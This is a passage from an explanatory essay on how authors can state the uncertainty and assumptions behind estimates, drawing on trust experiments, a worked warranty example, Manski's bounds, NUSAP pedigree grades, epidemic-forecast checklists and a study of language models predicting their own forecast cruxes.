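The mistake probably did less damage than the table suggests. Partly on the basis of the projections, the government added about $1.5 billion to the health budget, less than the $2.1–2.7 billion the group's cost model had estimated was needed. It carried out few of the large building projects. Three big field hospitals were built, but so late that they admitted very few patients. Meyer-Rath and colleagues say they cannot claim that their projections directly caused any government action, since planners also had to consider the economy,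 politics and what was practical.

The group later declined to produce some numbers that the government wanted. Before the second wave, officials urgently asked when it would peak and how high. The modellers didn't know what was driving the rise in cases, so they built a set of warning indicators instead of making a projection. They also refused regular requests to estimate the effect of each restriction, because they had no good data that applied to South Africa. An author can reasonably make that choice if readers are likely to treat any number as a forecast. But officials still had to decide, without a calculation, which restrictions to keep.

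### What a range does to trust

Scientists, journalists and doctors often leave out uncertainty because they expect people to trust them less if they mention it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, including David Spiegelhalter, tested this in four experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, some people saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

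Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison early in the pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used the estimate that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. The table shows how much each addition changed trust, in standard deviations, compared with the figure alone.

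| | Range added | Statement in words added |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number, van der Bles and colleagues | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the number, Kerr and colleagues | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source, van der Bles and colleagues | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Trust in the source, Kerr and colleagues | no clear change | −0.09 |

Giving a range therefore reduced trust in the number only slightly and did not clearly reduce trust in its source. A vague statement that the number might be wrong reduced trust more. Van der Bles and colleagues also tested this on 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers think the figure slightly less certain, but had no detectable effect on their trust in it.

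Other research mostly agrees, with exceptions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier work in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving future COVID-19 deaths as a range lowered people's general trust in scientists. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a more recent review, finds mostly positive or neutral effects on credibility and adds that people may prefer narrower ranges. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) reports an experiment that used blurred symbols to show how uncertain a map's data were. Slight blurring did not clearly reduce trust, but heavier blurring did, especially trust in the map's accuracy.

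These results should reassure an author who worries about losing readers' trust, but they give less reason to think that readers make use of a range. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the width of the unemployment range, people did not see the figure as significantly more or less uncertain. As in the survey about birds, each person saw only one width, and may not have known whether a range of 142,000 people was wide or narrow.

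In a second experiment, Kerr and colleagues told 2,309 British adults either how many people had died of COVID-19 per day in the past week or how many a model projected would die per day in the next. The projection was 591 deaths a day, and some people also saw its range, from 371 to 1,081. More worryingly, those people rated the projection no more uncertain than people who had seen only the 591. The range did not reduce trust, possibly because it had so little effect on what readers thought. The word "estimated" may have even less effect. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, people who read "an estimated 116,000" found the figure just as certain as people who read "116,000".

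### From ranges to assumptions

A range and an assumption give a reader different information. The range from 371 to 1,081 shows how far off the number might be according to the model, while "if people keep to the rules" is a condition for the model to apply. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) likewise distinguishes the uncertainty in surveys and polls from results that change with the assumptions. Kerr and colleagues draw a related distinction between *direct* uncertainty about a number and *indirect* uncertainty about the evidence behind it, which authors usually express as a list of caveats. Their experiments and those of van der Bles and colleagues tested only direct uncertainty.

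*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), by Lauren Howe and four colleagues, describes an experiment that compared giving a range with adding a caveat about something the prediction left out. The 1,174 American adults in the experiment read a prediction that the sea would rise about 4 feet in a century. Some also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. According to Stanford's summary of the results, high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points more common among those who saw both limits than among those who saw only the 4 feet.

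Half of the participants also read that storm surges could make the effects of the rise worse in ways nobody can predict. This removed the benefit of giving the limits and left the share with high trust 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who had seen only the 4-foot figure. The result held at every level of education and in both political parties. Howe suggests scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable limits and avoid overwhelming people with factors that nobody can quantify.

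For invented inputs, that advice could make matters worse. The most important uncertainty in Ord's estimate for the collider was the chance of disaster if the safety argument failed, which nobody could put limits on. In the South African projections, it was whether there would be a single wave. An author who gave only the uncertainty that has clear limits would leave out what the reader most needs to know. However, not every caveat reduces trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading that an estimate of Britain's GDP was likely to be revised did not affect people's trust in its source.

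Van der Bles and colleagues also accept that people who had not realised a number was uncertain may reasonably trust it less when they find out. Someone who learns that an author invented two of the three inputs should trust the result less, and an author who wants to be understood should hope for that. Readers should not lose trust in the author for admitting it, and the experiments found smaller effects on trust in the source than on trust in the number.

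None of these trust experiments attached an explicit "if" to a number and checked later whether readers still had it in mind. Researchers could tell one group that the computer has a 46% chance of breaking this year if the monthly chance is 5%, and tell another group only the 46%. A week later, both groups would learn that the monthly chance is really 1% and estimate the yearly chance. Readers who remembered the condition should give an estimate close to the correct 11%. If both groups stayed equally close to 46%, the "if" would have made no difference to their estimates, however much they trusted the writer.

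## How to state assumptions so that readers can judge them

Suppose a shop assistant tells a student, "Your computer has a 46% chance of failing this year", and offers her a $300 warranty that will pay for one $1,000 replacement. She can't tell whether to buy the warranty, because the assistant has given her nothing to check.

### Improving one sentence

The assistant should first say what kind of number the 46% is. If it is only an illustration, she should ignore it when deciding. If it is a conditional estimate, she needs to know the condition. If it is his forecast, she can ask how accurate his earlier forecasts were.

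Writers should give each input, its source and how far off it might be. A 5% monthly chance of a breakdown deserves more trust if it comes from repair records than if the writer made it up. A reader who knows the figure is made up may be able to find a better one. If the writer thinks the monthly chance could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the chance of a breakdown within a year could be anywhere from 11% to 93%.

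The warranty costs 30% of what it pays out, so on average it is worth buying if the chance of a breakdown within the year is above 30%. If the months are independent, the monthly chance that gives 30% a year is:

1 − 0.7^(1/12) = 2.9%

This break-even value depends on a structural assumption. The table compares independent months with the two other patterns of breakdowns described at the start.

| Pattern of breakdowns | Yearly chance at 5% a month | Break-even monthly chance |
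|---|---|---|
| Months are independent | 46% | 2.9% |
| No computer breaks more than once | 60% | 2.5% |
| The same computers break every month | 5% | 30% |

If the same few computers cause all the trouble, the warranty is a bad buy at 5% a month. An assistant who doesn't say he assumed independence could therefore mislead her even if his 5% figure is right.

She also needs to know which input matters most to her decision, which may not be the one that changes the result most. Raising the monthly chance from 5% to 20% adds 47 percentage points to the yearly chance, but she should still buy the warranty. Lowering it from 5% to 2% subtracts only 24 points, but then she should not buy it. For this reason, *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* considers the most important scenarios for a decision maker to be those that vary both the choice and an uncertain factor, to see whether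 the best choice changes.

An input the assistant never mentioned could matter just as much. If half of all breakdowns needed only a $200 repair, and the warranty covered just the first breakdown, it would pay out $600 on average for each computer that broke. The break-even value would rise to 50% a year, or 5.6% a month, and his own figures would no longer justify buying the warranty.

The student should also hear how likely the assumptions are to hold, because a forecast depends on that likelihood. For the year, the optimist forecasts 33% and the pessimist forecasts 66%. Both figures are above 30%, so they can agree to buy the warranty without settling their disagreement.

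The yearly break-even value is safer to give than the monthly one. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the monthly rate is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is 20%, has an average monthly rate of 4.8%. That is well above the monthly break-even value of 2.9%, but her chance of a breakdown within the year is only 28%, which is below the yearly break-even value of about 30%.

The assistant should say in advance what evidence would change his mind, so that she knows what to look up and he can't easily dismiss what she finds. The best evidence would be the share of similar computers that came back for repair within a year, because she could compare it directly with 30%, whatever the pattern of breakdowns.

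Finally, he should round the result to suit its uncertainty. In a conditional estimate, "46%" is useful because a reader who has the inputs can check the arithmetic, but the second digit adds little to a forecast based on such a doubtful input. If 46% is the right probability, saying 50% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0016. But rounding one in a thousand down to zero would present a small risk as impossible, and rounding 33% to 30% would hide that the warranty is slightly better than break-even.

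An assistant who shares the optimist's beliefs could put nearly all of this into a few sentences:

> "If a computer like this has a 5% chance of breaking down each month, and each month is independent of the others, it has a 46% chance of breaking down within a year. I made up the 5%. The real figure could easily be 1%, or possibly 20%, so my forecast for the year is about one in three. On average, the warranty is worth its price if the chance of a breakdown within a year is above 30%. If the repair desk says fewer than 30 in 100 of these computers come back in their first year, the warranty isn't worth buying."

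The student now has one thing to judge, which is whether the chance of a breakdown this year is above 30%. (She might sensibly buy the warranty at a lower chance if she couldn't afford to lose $1,000 at once.)

### Weak assumptions first

The assistant starts with a strong assumption and then admits his doubts about it. The economist Charles Manski advises researchers to do the reverse. They should first work out what follows from assumptions weak enough to be credible, and then what stronger but less credible ones would add. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), he calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

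His simplest case is missing data. Suppose the manufacturer writes to 1,000 customers, 700 reply, and 70 of those say their computer broke down in its first year.

| Assumption about the 300 who did not reply | Share of all 1,000 computers that broke down |
|---|---|
| None | 7–37% |
| At most twice as likely to have had a breakdown as those who replied | 7–13% |
| Exactly as likely | 10% |

The range runs from 7%, if none of the 300 had a breakdown, to 37%, if all of them did. It is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of customers didn't reply, so writing to a million customers would not narrow it if 30% of them still failed to reply. Researchers often report only a single figure like the 10%, so readers can't see how much of its precision comes from the assumption.

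A break-even value, here 30%, makes the wide range more useful. The range includes 30%, so it doesn't settle whether to buy the warranty. But the share of broken computers can exceed 30% only if more than 77% of the customers who didn't reply had a computer break, and most readers could judge whether that is plausible.

Stronger assumptions can also be tested. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records narrow the survival rate under a treatment only to 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% respectively. If the rate is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is 50–60%. If the last range had been 65–100%, no rate would have fitted all three, so the assumption would have been false.

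Critics object that weak assumptions give ranges too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, later came to agree. Manski replies that researchers should then admit they cannot draw a stronger conclusion. For people who must still decide, he recommends choosing the option that could fall short of the best choice by the least. With a range of 7–37%, buying the warranty could cost up to $230 more on average than refusing it, while refusing could cost up to $70 more than buying. The rule therefore favours refusing, and the student can apply it without saying how likely any assumption is.

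The method needs some data. Without any, as with the chance of disaster if the collider's safety argument is flawed, weak assumptions give a useless range of 0% to 100%. Manski also expects weak assumptions to win wider agreement, and he thinks scientists who want people's trust should state what they don't know. He supports these claims, which are partly about readers, with argument rather than experiments.

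### A grade beside each number

A range of 1–20% shows how far off the assistant thinks his 5% might be, but not whether he has any basis for the range. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, illustrate the difference with a marksman with faulty sights, whose shots land close together but in the wrong place. They call the scatter of the shots the *spread* and the reliability of the process the *grade*, and either can be good when the other is bad.

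Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised a notation called NUSAP, whose letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The assessment is a short judgement such as "optimistic", and the pedigree describes how the number was produced. In an example from a guide by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, experts rate the pedigree by giving the number 0 to 4 points on each of four criteria: how closely it represents the quantity wanted, how much observation supports it, how sound the method was, and whether anyone has checked it against independent data. For observation, an educated guess scores 1 and crude speculation scores 0.

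The assistant's 5% might score 2, 1, 0 and 0, for a total of 3 out of 16. He could then report it as "5; % a month; 1–20; rough guess; 3/16". The $1,000 replacement cost, which he can read off a price tag, would score close to 16.

PBL recommends plotting each input's score against how much the input contributes to the uncertainty of the result. A weak but influential input, like the monthly rate, is the one to improve. A sensitivity analysis would also identify the influential inputs, but it would not distinguish a careful measurement from a guess with the same range.

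The scores are themselves judgements, and adding them up can hide a serious fault. A figure that measures the wrong thing extremely well could score 0, 4, 4 and 4, a good-looking total of 12 out of 16. *Towards a Synthesis* says the notation can display uncertainty in a "self-explanatory" way. That is doubtful, since PBL needs several paragraphs to explain its diagrams. The paper's three case studies show that analysts can apply the method, but only a test on readers could show whether someone new to the notation understands "3/16".

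### A checklist for epidemic forecasts

Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, present EPIFORGE 2020, a 19-item checklist. A panel of 46 people, including modellers and users of models, rated the importance of draft items from 1 to 10. Items that averaged at least 8 stayed on the list, and those that averaged below 5 were removed.

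Several checklist items cover what the student would ask: whether the study is a forecast, where the data came from, what the model assumes and how uncertain the result is. To help people check the forecast later, authors should also say whether they made it before the events, date each version and compare its accuracy with that of a simple benchmark. They should explain the uncertainty in nontechnical terms. The checklist does not cover how likely the assumptions are to hold, or at what value of an input a decision would change.

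According to *The EPIFORGE 2020 statement*, people who attended the final meeting could try the checklist on their own forecasts, including some for COVID-19, and this led to no changes. The trial tested the checklist with authors but not with readers. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates* later turned the checklist into a score out of 18 for studies that map the risk of mosquito-borne viruses. The score measures whether a study reports its assumptions, so a study with absurd assumptions can still score well.

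Authors may also ignore much of a checklist. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* found that no study followed every item of a similar checklist, and that the median study followed 46% of the items. *Adherence of SARS‐CoV‐2 Seroepidemiologic Studies to the ROSES‐S Reporting Guideline* covered 199 studies of COVID-19 antibodies and found a median of 48% for a different checklist.

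There is little evidence on whether better reporting leads to better decisions. *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response* reviewed 33 studies that discussed how useful outbreak models had been. All of them relied on subjective reflection to judge usefulness.

### Checking the assumptions and the model separately

If an author records the assumptions and the date, others can later check the assumptions separately from the calculation. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, by Emily Howerton and colleagues (2023), checks the assumptions separately for 14 rounds of projections that the Hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, usually made by combining high and low values of two factors, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how fast a new variant would spread.

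Howerton and colleagues had enough data to check 19 of these factors. For 14 of them, the true value was between the high and low values at least half of the time, or at the end of the period if the scenario specified only an end value. This test is easy to pass if the high and low values are far apart. They could not check seven other factors, three about social restrictions and four about hypothetical variants. An author who wants readers to be able to check an assumption should therefore write "if 70% of adults have had a vaccine by June" rather than "if people are careful".

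Unanticipated variants made the scenarios unrealistic in seven of the 14 rounds. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, with a median of 16. Publishing the projections took an average of five weeks once the scenarios were fixed, and one further round was out of date before publication because of Omicron. Authors with such a record could use it to put an expiry date on their estimates.

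Howerton and colleagues judged the models only on the scenarios and weeks that came closest to what had happened, 31% of the total. The Hub's combined projections gave ranges that should have contained the true number of cases 95% of the time but contained it 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the median individual model. So the projections were overconfident even when their assumptions roughly held.

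Good assumptions did not guarantee good projections. The Hub's scenarios included accurate assumptions about how easily the Delta variant spread, but its models failed to project the timing and size of the Delta wave. For the first Omicron wave, both the scenarios and the projections were good. The most realistic scenarios gave the most accurate projections in only 57% of comparisons, which suggests that some projections were accurate despite unrealistic assumptions. Howerton and colleagues add that choosing scenarios afterwards may "tip the scales" in favour of projections over forecasts, because a forecaster can't submit several forecasts and have only the most realistic one scored.

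Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, advise scoring only the realistic scenarios when no better method is possible. Suppose the manufacturer projects that 46% of a batch of computers will break down within a year if 5% fail each month. In fact 8% fail each month, and 46% of the batch breaks down. The projection matches the outcome, but assuming independent months, a rate of 8% would give 63%, so the model was wrong by 17 percentage points. The error in the assumed monthly rate offset the model's error.

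One better method is to rerun the model with the true conditions in many places and see how its error varies with those conditions. Another is to estimate what would have happened if the assumption had held, for example by comparing hospital admissions in states with different vaccination rates. A model can be rerun only if its author recorded the whole calculation, including its structure, so an estimate made by intuition can't be checked by the first method.

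### Whether forecasters can name what their number depends on

All this advice depends on authors knowing which assumptions matter to their estimates. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models know this about their own forecasts. A model can forecast the same event many times, and the paper defines a *crux* as a question on which those forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

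A model made nine forecasts for each of 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, using scouting reports written beforehand. It also predicted from the reports which questions the forecasts would differ on, called cruxes. It then compared the finished forecasts in pairs to find the actual cruxes. For each game, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 predicted cruxes and up to 25 actual ones, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained both kinds.

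On average, 13% of the groups did. If the model's expectations had been no different from the real cruxes, the figure would have been about 39%, which is what Reber and colleagues got by shuffling the labels "expected" and "real". For 15 questions from Metaculus, the figures were 40% and 71%. In one game, the model expected free throws to be a crux, but its forecasts differed over whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking the model to be more specific did not increase the overlap.

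Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came closer. The overlap was 19% for basketball (25% after shuffling) and 48% for Metaculus (44% after shuffling). But a single forecast still missed many of the questions on which the other forecasts differed.

The models that named the cruxes were small, and the Metaculus one had no access to the web searches behind the forecasts. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, so the ones the models missed may have mattered little. Another test, CruxBench, measures how far a prediction market moves when the answer to a named crux becomes known. Reber and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.016 bits (a unit of information), compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random. Neither result shows how well people would do.

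Comparing forecasts also can't reveal an assumption that all of them share. The optimistic and pessimistic projections for South Africa both assumed a single wave of infections, so a search for disagreements between them would have missed the most important assumption. An author can ask two or three people to build the calculation separately and list where their versions differ. Someone who doubts the result should then look for assumptions that all the versions share.

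### Lists that nobody reads

An author who follows all of this advice may produce a list too long for readers to finish. Costanza and colleagues describe an adviser who puts the chance of a serious accident at one in a million. Writing out every caveat makes his statement "tedious and incomprehensible" to lay readers, but if he leaves the caveats out, critics can accuse him of false certainty.

He can avoid some of this by stating the assumption most likely to change the reader's decision in the same sentence as the number and listing the rest in an appendix. The student needs the 30%, while an engineer who wants to redo the calculation also needs the rest. One prominent condition is less to remember than twenty, though researchers would have to test whether readers do remember it.

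A long list of assumptions can also protect its author, who can blame one of them whatever happens. Suppose an estimate of 46% depends on twenty independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold. The chance that they all hold is 36%. If the author doesn't say how likely the event is when an assumption fails, the overall probability could be anywhere from 16% to 81%, by the reasoning Manski applies to missing replies. Many of the twenty might make little difference if they failed, but readers can't know that unless the author says which ones matter.

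The simplest protection is to ask the author for a forecast as well, because it will be scored on what happens, whichever assumption fails. Some authors will reasonably refuse, as the South African modellers did when they didn't know what was driving the second wave. They can still say in advance how to check whether each important assumption held. If the estimate turns out to be wrong, a failed assumption excuses it only if the author had listed that assumption and rerunning the calculation with the true value gives roughly what happened.
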